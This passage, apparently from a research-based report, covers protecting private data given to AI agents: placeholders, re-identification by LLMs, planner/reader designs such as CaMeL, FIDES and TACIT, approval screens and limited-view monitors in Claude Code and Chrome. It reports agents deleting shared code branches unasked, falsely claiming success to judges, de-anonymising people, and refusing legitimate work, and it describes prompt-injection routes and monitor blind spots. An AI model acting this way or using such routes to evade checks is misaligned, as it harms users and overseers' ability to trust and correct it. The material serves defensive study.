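On everyday tasks, good placeholders can have little overall effect on an agent's success rate. Yuan and Li ran four models on 138 Android tasks, and success rates with placeholders ranged from 3.6 percentage points below the unprotected rate to 2.2 points above it. Gemini 3 Flash completed three more tasks with placeholders than without.

*GUIGuard-Bench* measured how hiding parts of a screenshot changes an agent's plan. Each model planned the steps of recorded tasks from the original screenshots and again from altered ones. GPT-5 then scored how closely the plans agreed, from 0 to 4, where 3 means mostly the same.

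| Model | Black boxes | Mosaic | Random blocks | Substitute text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.63 | 3.23 | 3.03 | 2.43 |
| GPT-5.3 | 2.76 | 2.70 | 2.88 | 2.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.69 | 2.75 | 2.72 | 2.52 |

A model may produce somewhat different plans even from identical screenshots, so the alterations don't account for the whole distance from 4. Substitute text, which another model wrote to look realistic, changed the plans most. It gives the model false details to plan around, such as an invented name, whereas a black box shows that something is missing. Substitute text also protected less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to recover 81.2% of private items from screenshots with substitute text, compared with 93.4% from those with black boxes.

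One compromise is to hide only what the task doesn't require. *GUIGuard-Bench* labels each private item as essential to the task or not. In trials with working phone agents, leaving the essential items visible improved success, but the agents still did worse than with no protection, mainly because the software missed some private items and masked others that it should have left alone. Eight models that examined Android screenshots correctly judged whether anything private was present 89.0% of the time on average, but they found only 52.9% of the individual items. On PC screenshots they found 13.5%.

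In *CAPED* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), software on the user's side works out what the task requires and hides the rest of each screenshot before sending it to the agent. To send a beach photo to Bob, for example, the agent needs to see Bob's name and that photo, but not the neighbouring chats and pictures. In a test with planted private details, this method reduced a measure of leakage on completed tasks from 0.766 to 0.268. Hiding text alone reduced it only to 0.752, because much of the private information was in images. On 116 standard tasks, the agent completed 64 with this protection and 77 without it.

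### Whether the agent can work out what is hidden

Even if a placeholder replaces a person's name, the rest of the text may still identify them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their real identities. They removed names, account handles and other direct identifiers from descriptions of these users, then gave the descriptions to an agent with web search. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. These users had not tried to stay anonymous, so they were probably easier to identify than most. The agent also identified 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews, as far as Lermen and colleagues could confirm by hand.

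Agents may re-identify people in anonymous data even when nobody asks them to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents two small tables of records, one of them anonymous, with exactly one person appearing in both. The user asked an ordinary question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 linked that person's two records in 70% to 80% of cases and GPT-5 in 0% to 25%, depending on the kind of clue.

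An instruction to protect privacy reduced Claude's average from 77% to 7%, while its task-completion score fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. When the user asked for a specific person, the same instruction reduced the task-completion score from 0.99 to 0.45, because Claude also refused legitimate parts of the work. The amount of detail also matters. Ko and colleagues were able to confirm one identification that an agent with web search made from 30 masked ChatGPT conversations.

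An invoice usually contains less personal detail than an interview or a long chat. But a payments agent may also see what the company bought, where the goods went and what earlier emails discussed. Using one label per entity makes placeholders useful, but it also collects these clues under VENDOR-1, which makes the vendor easier to identify. Yuan and Li found that the labels themselves added little to the risk, exposing about 3% of the values that plain erasure had protected. But a model could still recover between 12% and 22% of private values, in whole or in part, from everything the device uploaded, mostly because the transform had failed to erase them properly.

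A model that predicts a company's share price from an old article may remember what happened next, so finance researchers hide the company's name from it. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025), which swaps names between documents for this purpose, cites evidence that telling a model to ignore later events does not fully work.

Mullins, a researcher at UC San Diego, describes a stricter method called entity neutering. A model repeatedly masks and rephrases the text until a separate model can no longer name the company. Across more than 500,000 financial news articles altered this way, models identified the company no more often than chance. Their judgement of whether the news was good or bad matched their judgement of the original article more than 90% of the time.

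Wu and colleagues found a larger drop in performance when they used the same kind of procedure on investor calls, where downgrades were harder to predict from the altered transcripts. Predicting a downgrade from a long transcript may require more detail than judging the tone of a news article. Wu and colleagues also cite research in which models often recognised companies from masked text by reconstructing names and dates from the context. A transform can therefore remove information that the agent needs without hiding the company's identity.

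Removing more text improves protection but makes the result less useful. In *RedacBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4's security score rose from 44.6 with simple masking to 68.5 after two rounds of a more aggressive method, while its usefulness score fell from 78.3 to 55.8.

So a reviewer who sees VENDOR-1 in the agent's view may be wrong to assume that the agent didn't know the supplier. Suppose the agent recognises Marsh Lane from its products and location, recalls that the firm is in financial trouble, and puts a routine payment on hold. Nothing in the recorded view justifies the hold, so the reviewer treats it as a mistake. If the agent had confused Marsh Lane with another printer, the hold would be a mistake, but the reviewer still wouldn't find its cause in the view.

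In decisions about people, the same assumption can make an overseer too lenient. A reviewer may conclude that a loan refusal was free of gender bias because the transform removed the applicant's name and pronouns, even though the agent inferred the applicant's gender from their school or sports club.

However, if two originals produce exactly the same view, no background knowledge can help the agent use that view to tell them apart. An agent that correctly guesses that VENDOR-1 is Marsh Lane still cannot see the fraud, because the view shows ACCOUNT-3 for both the genuine account and the fraudster's.

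### Choosing and testing a method

A company can choose a method by asking what the agent has to do with each hidden value.

| What the agent needs | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Redaction | An employee's home address on an invoice |
| The kind of value | General category | Checking that a form includes a phone number |
| Whether two values match | Numbered placeholder, one per entity | Comparing bank accounts |
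| Part of a value | Placeholder with parts the agent can request | Choosing a courier by city |
| Order or size | The real number, a range or a calculated comparison | Applying a spending limit |
| Natural-looking text | Realistic substitute, recorded in the mapping table | Correcting the style of a letter |
| Knowledge of the real company | The real name | Judging whether a supplier might fail |

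If the agent needs the real name to do its task, the company has to protect the name without hiding it from the agent, for example through the contracts and privately hosted models that Salesforce uses or plans to use.

The same value may need different treatment in different tasks. *MaskClaw* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that decides whether to show a screen, mask parts of it or ask the user, depending on the task, the recipient and the user's role. On 832 test cases, it raised the share of correct decisions from 53.3% to 71.7%, but more than a quarter were still wrong. For important fields such as bank accounts, it is safer for staff to set the rule in advance.

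Before deployment, the company can measure how the transform affects the agent's decisions by running the agent on both the original and altered versions of past invoices. For this test, it needs a model to which it is allowed to show the originals. It should also run the originals a second time, because the agent's decisions may vary between runs. Suppose the agent changes its decision on 3 of 300 invoices when the originals are repeated, and on 24 when it gets the altered versions. The transform then probably accounts for about 21 of the changes, or 7% of invoices. Staff can examine the changed decisions for merges and splits.

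If the agent produces a score, such as the chance that an invoice is a duplicate, the company can use what Wu and colleagues call the anonymization gap, the difference between the scores for the original and altered versions of a document, after allowing for the average weakening across all documents. The company can calculate it without knowing the right answers. In the test on credit ratings, predictions from the altered text were less reliable when the gap was larger, so staff could start by reading the invoices with the largest gaps.

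Another test is to ask a separate model to name the supplier from the agent's view. If the company has 50 equally common suppliers and gives the model a list of them, guessing would be right about 6 times in 300. If the model names 45 of the 300 correctly, the remaining text reveals some of the suppliers. The test should use real suppliers, because a model can't recognise an invented one, and the model should have the same search tools and past records as the agent. When *AURA* anonymises an interview transcript, it scores several possible rewrites for how much an attacking model can infer and how much useful content remains, then selects one.

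The company should add the identification rate to its table of views, so reviewers know how likely the agent was to recognise a supplier. It should also repeat the tests whenever it changes the agent's model or gives it new tools, since a newer model may recognise suppliers the old one did not.

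## Letting an agent act on data it never reads

The more detail a transform leaves in, the more easily a capable model can work out what is missing. Some designs largely avoid this compromise by keeping private or untrusted content out of the acting model's input. The model refers to a value by a symbol and decides what should happen to it, and ordinary software carries out the decision. This also protects against prompt injection, because the model never reads instructions hidden in the content.

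### Paying with a number from a vault

*AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Android built for agents. The phone replaces card numbers, addresses and similar values with placeholders before the agent receives a screen, file or message, and stores the real values in a vault. To pay a bill, the agent asks a trusted program to use the card's placeholder. The program checks whether the rules allow that use, asks the user for approval if necessary, and then enters the real number in the payment form.

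The program can also compare, check and combine hidden values. In the Marsh Lane example, the agent could ask whether the account on the invoice matches the one on file. If the program compared all eight digits, the forged invoice would fail the check, even though the agent saw neither number. The phone keeps track of where each value came from as the agent copies it or combines it with others.

Zhao and colleagues tested these protections on a payment app they had built, with its private fields already marked. AOHP passed all five checks. For example, account and card numbers reached the agent only as placeholders, and transfers required the user's consent. In ordinary apps, where nobody has marked the fields, the phone has to find private values and may miss some.

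A vault suits short values such as card numbers, which the agent can use without reading. An email or a contract is harder to handle this way, because something has to read it before the agent can do the task.

### A planner and a reading model

One solution, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between two models. The planner can use tools but never reads untrusted content. The reading model reads that content but has no tools. They might handle an invoice as follows:

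1. The user asks the agent to pay Marsh Lane's invoice if it matches the company's records.
2. The planner sees this request and a list of tools. It writes a plan to fetch the invoice, extract the amount and account number, compare them with the purchase order and the vendor file, and pay if both match.
3. An ordinary program fetches the invoice and stores its text under a name such as INVOICE-TEXT. The planner sees only the name.
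4. The reading model receives the text and a request for the amount and account number. The program accepts only an answer in the right form, such as a sum of money and eight digits.
5. The program makes the comparisons and either pays or stops.

Suppose the invoice contains hidden instructions to send the company's whole balance to the fraudster. The planner never reads them. The reading model might obey them, but it can only return an amount and an account number. The attack therefore can't add an action to the plan, though it can still make those two values wrong.

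Two systems from 2025 build on this pattern. In CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, the planner turns the user's request into a complete program before any content arrives. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system whose planner works step by step. The planner can ask the reading model a narrow question or read a stored text directly. FIDES restricts what the planner can do after it opens untrusted text.

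That option matters because the steps in some tasks depend on the content. Forwarding a report to a manager takes the same steps whatever the report says, but an agent asked to complete today's tasks from a to-do list can't plan the work until it knows what is on the list.

### Labels that travel with the data

Both systems also track where data comes from and where it may go, a technique called information-flow control. In FIDES, each piece of data has one label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result gets the more restrictive label. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write this rule as

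label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

where z is the result of combining x and y, and ⊔ means the least restrictive label that respects the limits on both. If x is trusted and y is not, z is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read x, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read y, only Ben and Cara may read z.

Before the agent uses a tool, the program checks the labels against two rules. For an action with consequences, such as a payment, the decision and any sensitive details must rest on trusted data. The agent can send data only if the decision to send it rests on trusted data or every recipient has permission to read it. The account number on an emailed invoice is untrusted, so paying that account would break the first rule. The program then blocks the payment or asks a person.

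### What the protection costs

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in banking, office work, Slack messaging and travel, with attacks planted in the data. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES stopped every attack when it had suitable rules. Without the rules, attacks succeeded even though the content was still hidden from the planner in variables. With the rules, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1, both old models by late 2026. Microsoft has since added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents.

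CaMeL's checks seem to reduce performance more. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found that turning them on halved CaMeL's success on the banking tasks. Their own agent, with checks always on, did about as well as CaMeL with its checks off, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. The program that runs their agent also comes with machine-checked proofs about how data can flow through it.

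Strict flow rules cause the most failures on tasks that require outside data. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) built an agent that fixes its whole plan before using any tool and rejects plans that break the rules. The rules reduced attack success to zero on AgentDojo, but task success fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. Most of the loss came from plans that used outside data in an action requiring trusted data, such as paying an invoice received by email.

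SPA also keeps the labels when it stores data for later. If a user asks the agent to save an invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday, the account number is still labeled untrusted on Tuesday, and the planner sees only a description of the stored data.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons understate the benefits, because they compare a protected agent working alone with an unprotected one that a person would normally supervise. They measured how often an agent needs a person's approval as well as how many tasks it completes. A planner that knew the rules and could plan around them completed up to 9% more tasks without help than FIDES did, and reduced interventions by a factor of up to 1.9. They counted interventions in runs without attacks and assumed the person would approve, so the figures measure the reviewer's workload but not how well a reviewer would catch a bad action.

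### Comparing contracts that the agent cannot read

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system from the Swiss university EPFL that applies similar ideas to secrets. CaMeL and FIDES trust the planner and isolate the model that reads the data. TACIT is designed for the opposite case, in which the acting model runs on somebody else's servers and must not see the secrets, but a local model may read them.

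In the main example, a user asks the agent to compare classified contracts and summarise the changes. The agent writes a short program that fetches the contracts, finds the differences between matching documents, has the local model summarise them, and saves the summary. The contracts arrive in a wrapper that the agent has no permission to open.

The agent's program can still work on the wrapped text, but only with functions that have no side effects, meaning they calculate a result from their input and do nothing else. A function can count the words in a contract, for example, but can't save the text to an ordinary file or send it over the internet. Software checks the program before it runs and rejects any function that would do either. The result of each calculation is wrapped too, so a summary of a secret contract stays secret.

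When the program prints the summary, TACIT shows the real text on the user's screen but sends the agent only "Classified(\*\*\*\*)". If the user then asks how long the summary is, the agent can write code to count its characters. The user sees the count, but the agent again sees only asterisks. The wrapped summary remains available for later requests, but the agent's permission to open the folder of contracts ends with the first request.

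Odersky and colleagues tested this on a software project with a folder of passwords, keys and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 planted attacks, which gave 120 trials, and added 11 attempts to obtain the secrets directly or by impersonating someone with authority. They ran each model through all 131 trials both with and without the wrapper.

| Model | No leak, with wrapper | No leak, without wrapper | Tasks completed, with wrapper | Tasks completed, without wrapper |
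|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 131 of 131 | 129 of 131 | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 131 of 131 | 120 of 131 | 90.0% | 88.3% |

The completion rates cover only the 120 trials with ordinary tasks. Without the wrapper, Claude often ran out of time or turns, and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an attack, so its lower rate doesn't show that the wrapper made Claude more capable.

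Writing programs in TACIT's strict language did not make agents much worse at other work. In six comparisons on customer-service tasks, their success rate rose by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. On a set of software repairs, it fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

Odersky and colleagues also ran TACIT on AgentDojo and compared its task success with the figures published for CaMeL:

| Tasks | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL, o4-mini-high | TACIT, o4-mini-high |
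|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Office work | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

The paper describes the results as comparable, but with o4-mini-high, TACIT did worse in all four areas, and by more than 28 points on office work. Each system let through one attack in 1,926 trials. In the attack that TACIT let through, the user asked the agent to book a particular hotel, and an attacker had planted praise for another hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the hotel the user wanted but quoted the reviews to the user, including the planted praise. This broke none of TACIT's rules, because hotel reviews are public and the user is allowed to read them.

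### What the guarantees leave out

These designs limit where data can go and which actions outside content can trigger, but they don't ensure that the content is true. Odersky and colleagues state that an agent using TACIT may still produce wrong results. Girrens and Wang make a similar point about planning with the example of an invoice, where an attacker's account number can misdirect a payment even when every step of the plan is correct.

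A trust label records a value's source, which is only a rough guide to whether the value is right. The genuine Marsh Lane invoice and the forged one both arrive by email, so the account numbers on both are untrusted. If an employee mistypes an account number in the vendor file, the wrong number counts as trusted and the payment can go ahead. A plan can still avoid some errors by taking important values from the safest source. For example, a plan that always pays the account on file is unaffected by a false number on an invoice, provided fraudsters can't change the file.

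Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used proof-checking software to establish what several of these designs can prevent. In one of the paper's 25 small examples, the reading model receives a user's private notes and an attacker's email and drafts a reply, which the agent then sends to the attacker as planned. The email can't make the agent take an extra action, but it can make the reading model copy the notes into the reply. Separating the models therefore stops an attacker from adding actions to the plan, but not from changing the content of a value that the plan uses.

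Labels fix this leak. The reply depends on private notes, so it is labeled private and the program blocks it. But the program also blocks an honest reply, because the reading model had the notes in its input when it wrote that too.

Information can also leak through a choice between harmless messages. In another of Dongol's examples, the plan sends the attacker "1" or "0", depending on the reading model's answer. Both numbers are public, so both pass the check, but an attacker who controls the answer can use them to learn something about the notes. CaMeL has a stricter mode that also labels data according to the conditions behind it. But Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL updates a value's label only when a step runs, so a value that stays the same because of a secret can reveal the secret while remaining labelled public.

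TACIT has similar limits. An agent could reveal a little about a secret by making its program take longer for some secrets than for others. If the agent can run outside programs, TACIT does not check what those programs do.

### Approving data instead of actions

Rejecting all untrusted data makes many tasks impossible, so a company will probably let a person approve exceptions. Kolluri and colleagues compare two ways of doing this, using an email that lists ten tasks. If the planner reads the email without approval, a person has to approve each of the ten actions that follow. With Prudentia, the agent they built on top of FIDES, the person can instead confirm that the email is trustworthy. Prudentia then relabels the email as trusted and can do all ten tasks without asking again.

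This saves nine interruptions but makes the remaining decision much more important, because the person is approving whatever the planner may do after reading the email, including actions that aren't on the list. They also need to see exactly the text the planner will receive, because an email program may hide white text on a white background, and a person who reads the email there could approve an instruction they never saw.

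### What the planner cannot notice

A person who opens an invoice for a thousand printed leaflets and finds a charge for a helicopter will stop and ask about it. A planner can't do this because it sees only INVOICE-TEXT, whatever the invoice contains. The model that reads the invoice might detect the helicopter charge, but it has no way to report it if the program accepts only an amount and an account number.

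TACIT's contract task has the same weakness. Suppose the agent matches contracts by file name, and two files called "renewal" are agreements with different suppliers. The summary lists dozens of changes that never happened. The agent sees "Classified(\*\*\*\*)" and tells the user that the comparison is complete. The user can read the summary but doesn't know how the agent matched the files, and may conclude that a supplier has rewritten the whole contract.

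The user could ask the agent about a strange clause, but quoting the clause would show the agent secret text. It is safer for the planner to turn its assumptions into checks that the trusted program or local model can run. Before comparing two contracts, the program could check that both name the same supplier and warn the user if they don't. For an invoice, the reading model's answer could include a yes-or-no field for anything unusual. A "yes" could send the invoice to a person, but a "no" shouldn't count as proof that the invoice is safe, because an attacker might manipulate the answer.

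A plan can be easier to review when the planner hasn't read the data. A planner that writes the whole plan in advance sees only the user's request, the tool descriptions and perhaps some descriptions of stored data. A reviewer can read all of this and judge whether the plan was reasonable without opening any invoices. In FIDES, the reviewer also needs to know which texts the planner opened and what answers it received. If a value is wrong, the reviewer needs the reading model's input too, because the mistake may have occurred when that model read the data.

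### What an approval screen should show

An approval screen has to bring together the plan, which the agent knows, and the real values, which it doesn't. Zhao and colleagues, the developers of AOHP, propose explaining each request by the data's source, purpose and destination and the effect of the action. For the forged invoice, the screen could begin with the plan: "Pay the account on the invoice if the amount matches the purchase order and the account matches the vendor file." Below it, the screen would list the values:

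| Item | Real value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Marsh Lane Printing | Emailed invoice |
| Amount to pay | $4,800 | Emailed invoice, extracted by the reading model |
| Amount ordered | $4,800 | Purchase order |
| Account to pay | 9385 4471 | Emailed invoice, extracted by the reading model |
| Account on file | 6120 4471 | Vendor file |
| Result of account check | Match | Comparison of the last four digits |

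The reviewer can see from the two account numbers that the payment would be wrong, and from the last row that the plan was reasonable but the comparison was faulty. Without the sources, the reviewer might not realise that the new account number came from the invoice. The reviewer also needs the plan to know that the payment depended on the two accounts matching.

The trusted program should produce this screen, because the agent doesn't have the real values and an attack may have influenced its explanation. In TACIT's terms, the screen belongs on the channel that only the user sees.

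The approval must also be limited to the exact action shown on the screen. Dongol analysed an agent that needs a user's approval before sending each message. If the approval allows the agent to send any one message, an instruction hidden in an email can make the agent send private data before it sends the approved reply. The program then blocks the reply because the approval has already been used. If the approval covers only the exact text and recipient, the agent cannot use it to send the private data.

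A payment approval should cover $4,800 to account 6120 4471, not $4,800 to ACCOUNT-3. Otherwise, a new invoice could change the number stored under ACCOUNT-3 after the reviewer approves the payment, and the money would go to an account the reviewer never saw.

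## Deciding what the reviewer or monitor should see

The approval screen for the forged invoice could show the plan and the real values separately because the planner had never read the invoice. Most agents read their data in some altered form, so the company has to decide which version the overseer sees: the original, the agent's view, both side by side, or less than either. Each choice hides some faults that another would reveal. A choice that suits a reviewer may be wrong for a monitor, which can read far more than a person but may obey instructions hidden in what it reads.

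### The original only

Before a payment goes out, the reviewer mainly has to decide whether it is right, and the original is usually enough for that. A reviewer who compares the account on the forged invoice with the one on file should stop the payment, whatever the agent saw. Because neither the transform nor the agent produces the original, their mistakes can't distort it.

For an agent that operates software, the closest equivalent is what the software has stored, such as files and database records. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two ways of judging 120 runs by such agents. A program that read the application's stored state agreed with human judges on 113 of them. A model that read the agent's steps and looked at selected screenshots agreed on 95, partly because a screenshot can look almost right when the task has failed.

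*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model-based checker that gathers its own evidence after an agent finishes. On Android tasks, the checker could settle 45% of runs from the screen alone and 82% when it also had access to stored files and records. With or without that access, it wrongly passed three of 41 failed runs. In one run, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three. Two other automated judges passed this run, but the phone's stored files showed the extra clips.

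Judges also do better when they can inspect the results of an agent's work themselves. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two models as judges of agents' work on files, databases, office documents and web searches, first from a record of the work and then with tools to inspect the results. With the tools, average scores rose from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2, on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes both wrong passes and wrong failures.

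But as the two Marsh Lane invoices showed, reviewers can't tell from the original whether the agent behaved reasonably. Companies usually handle this by saving the agent's view and opening it only after something goes wrong, when staff can also replay the decision. That works for wrong payments, but it misses payments that were correct only by luck, because nobody investigates a payment that reached the right supplier. A company that relies on originals should therefore also check the agent's view for a random sample of correct payments.

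### The agent's view only

An overseer who sees only what the agent saw can't blame it for failing to use facts it didn't have. Christian and Mazor's models could not ignore a detail once they had read it, so withholding the original data protects against hindsight more reliably than telling the overseer to disregard it. The agent's view is also easier to share. If the company has replaced names and account numbers before sending data to an outside model, it can send the same text to an outside monitor without revealing anything more.

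Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, separate the two judgements in a similar way. Their Universal Verifier, which judges web agents, gives one score for whether the user got what they wanted and another for how well the agent worked. The second score depends on whether each action was reasonable given the information the agent had at that step. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page may get full marks for its work, even though the user didn't get the product.

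People find it harder to agree on the quality of an agent's work than on the outcome. When two reviewers independently assessed each of 106 web tasks, they disagreed about the outcome in about 20% of cases and about quality in 27%. A company may want a second reviewer if it uses such judgements to discipline a supplier of agents or to retrain its own.

This choice gives the overseer the same blind spots as the agent. Anyone who sees ACCOUNT-3 in both places will approve the forged invoice. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, an overseer who saw only a web agent's last screenshot would have had little reason to object, because it showed suitably cheap shoes. The accessibility tree showed that the agent had searched by keyword instead of opening the category the user wanted, and that some prices were above the limit.

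A trusted program that compares the hidden values can partly make up for this, but it will report only the differences it was written to look for.

It is also easy to confuse what the agent saw with what it said happened. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) examines the mistakes of a GPT-4o judge. In one task, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second item in the first row but wrote that it was the right one, and the judge, which had no screenshot, accepted this claim. In another task, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then reported success, which the judge also accepted.

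Sun and colleagues separate observations from claims. A screenshot taken after an action, or a stored file, can show that the agent met a requirement, while the agent's message that it has finished can only suggest where to look. An approval screen could make the same distinction by labelling the agent's explanation as a claim.

### Both side by side

A reviewer can find a fault in the transform most directly by comparing the two versions. With the forged invoice, the reviewer would see two different account numbers in the original where the transformed version repeats ACCOUNT-3, and would immediately know that the transform had merged them.

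Showing an overseer more material may make it worse at using that material. Researchers have tested this with web pages by giving automated judges a screenshot, an accessibility tree or both. The table combines results for a GPT-4o mini judge from Lù and colleagues with results for the newer checker from Sun and colleagues.

| Judge's input | Precision, GPT-4o mini | Recall, GPT-4o mini | Accuracy, VeriCUA | Runs settled, VeriCUA |
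|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 64.5% | 78.3% | 80.0% | 33% |
| Accessibility trees | 61.5% | 86.1% | 76.7% | 85% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 80.0% | 75% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | Not tested | Not tested |

Precision is the share of runs the judge passed that human experts also passed, and recall is the share of successful runs that the judge passed. When its evidence did not show whether a run had succeeded, VeriCUA used its initial judgment, and the accuracy figures include those runs.

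Lù and colleagues suggest that the extra input distracted their judge, since precision was lower with both forms of the page than with the screenshot alone. The difference is small and the model is old. The judge was almost as precise when it saw no page, so it was probably relying heavily on the agent's description of its own steps. Distraction is clearer in a simpler test of whether the agent had repeated actions without making progress. The judge found 59% of the runs with this problem when it saw only the steps, but 17% when it also saw both forms of the page, though it then raised fewer false alarms.

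Adding the tree to the screenshots left VeriCUA's accuracy unchanged but more than doubled the share of runs it could settle. Shi and colleagues found that the best input varied with the task. Screenshots alone were best for text documents and the combination was best for spreadsheets, while for presentations the tree alone did about as well as the combination. These experiments compared two forms of the same page, so they are only indirect evidence about showing a redacted invoice next to its original. They do show that a company should test a combined display before assuming it is safest.

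The order in which the overseer sees the two versions may matter as much as how much it sees. Rosset and colleagues' verifier scores each run twice, first from the agent's text and actions and then with screenshots. They found that a judge with the screenshots may unintentionally use them to support a claim the agent made without evidence. A difference between the two scores marks the claim for closer inspection. For example, one agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the page it had read gave 2.8%.

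A human reviewer could work in the same order, reading what the agent saw, recording whether the decision was reasonable, and only then opening the original data to judge whether it was right. This prevents hindsight from affecting the first judgment, but it takes longer and suits later reviews better than urgent approvals.

Rosset and colleagues also had people review in two stages. Reviewers judged each web task on their own, then saw the verifier's verdict and reasons. They changed 34 (16.6%) of their judgements about the outcome, 31 of them from success to failure. One reviewer had given an agent credit for listing a shop's services because they sounded plausible, then noticed that no screenshot showed them. Some reviewers may have deferred to the verifier, but the study could measure its influence because their first answers were already on record.

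Even a side-by-side display can't reveal a fact that is missing from both sides, such as an earlier payment in a ledger that nobody opened. It also takes a lot of compute. Rosset and colleagues' verifier needed 65 model calls for a typical run with 47 screenshots. Giving a monitor the original data may also defeat the purpose of altering it, since this exposes private details to another model and lets an attacker's text reach the monitor.

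### Less than either in Claude Code

That last danger is one reason to show a monitor very little. Claude Code originally asked the user before running commands or changing files, and users approved 93% of the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that takes over most of these decisions. The monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the exact commands the agent wants to run. Software removes the results of earlier tool calls and everything the agent has written in its own words.

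The monitor does not see the agent's words because they might persuade it. An agent could write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that a file was its own, and the monitor might believe it. Anthropic wants the monitor to judge only what the agent did. The monitor also does not see tool results, because hostile instructions enter through them. It rarely needs them, since sending a file of passwords to an unknown website is wrong whatever prompted the agent to do it.

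When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results to the monitor's input, the monitor did worse on a set of overeager actions, in which the agent had taken more initiative than the user wanted. One such agent deleted branches of code on a shared server after a request to "clean up old branches". Anthropic's explanation is that a shorter record is easier to read and contains less of the agent's framing of its actions. A version given only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested. The user's messages were therefore worth including even though they made the monitor miss more dangerous actions.

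The monitor's fast first stage outputs yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. A slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flagged.

| Test | Actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The ordinary actions came from Anthropic's own staff. A wrongful block usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. The 17% is a rough figure because it represents about nine actions out of 52, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. It isn't clear that showing it more of the data would have corrected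 that mistake.

Anthropic admits that with this design, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the monitor can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. The same design would be weak at checking payments. A monitor that sees "pay matching invoices" and "pay $4,800 to ACCOUNT-3" has no basis for flagging the payment, whether the account number that ACCOUNT-3 stands for came from the vendor file, came from a forged invoice or was invented.

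Other parts of the system have to cover what the monitor can't see. In Claude Code, a separate scan examines tool results for hostile instructions before the agent reads them. For payments, a company could use the source labels from information-flow control to show the monitor that the account number came from an emailed invoice, without showing it any of the invoice's text.

When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent receives its instructions as if they came from the user. A monitor that sees only the second agent's session may then treat every instruction as authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while the user's real request is still visible, and checks the second agent's actions when it returns the result.

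### Less than either in Chrome

Google uses a similar design for the agent in its Chrome browser, as described in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025). A separate model called the User Alignment Critic checks each action after the agent has planned it. The critic sees only metadata describing the action, not the unfiltered content of web pages. It vetoes actions that don't serve the user's goal and sends the agent the reason. After repeated failures, the agent can hand control back to the user.

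Google reasons that a web page can't directly corrupt a model that never reads it. Parker acknowledges that the critic "has less context" but argues that its job is also simpler, since it only has to approve or reject. The design draws partly on the pattern that separates a planner from a reading model. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still describes the critic as seeing only metadata, so Google appears to have kept this limit as the product developed.

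Chrome's design gives the user, the agent and the critic different views. The user sees the whole page, including advertisements. The agent's view leaves out embedded content from websites unrelated to the task, and the critic doesn't see the page. Users can follow a log of the agent's steps and must approve purchases and other serious actions, so they can check things the critic can't, such as whether the shirt in the basket is the right one. Parker gives no error rates for the critic, so readers can't compare its performance with that of Claude Code's monitor.

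### Adding a few facts

The right additional facts can considerably improve a monitor with a narrow view. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a two-week trial in which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Apollo shared the attacks that succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it more context about each action.

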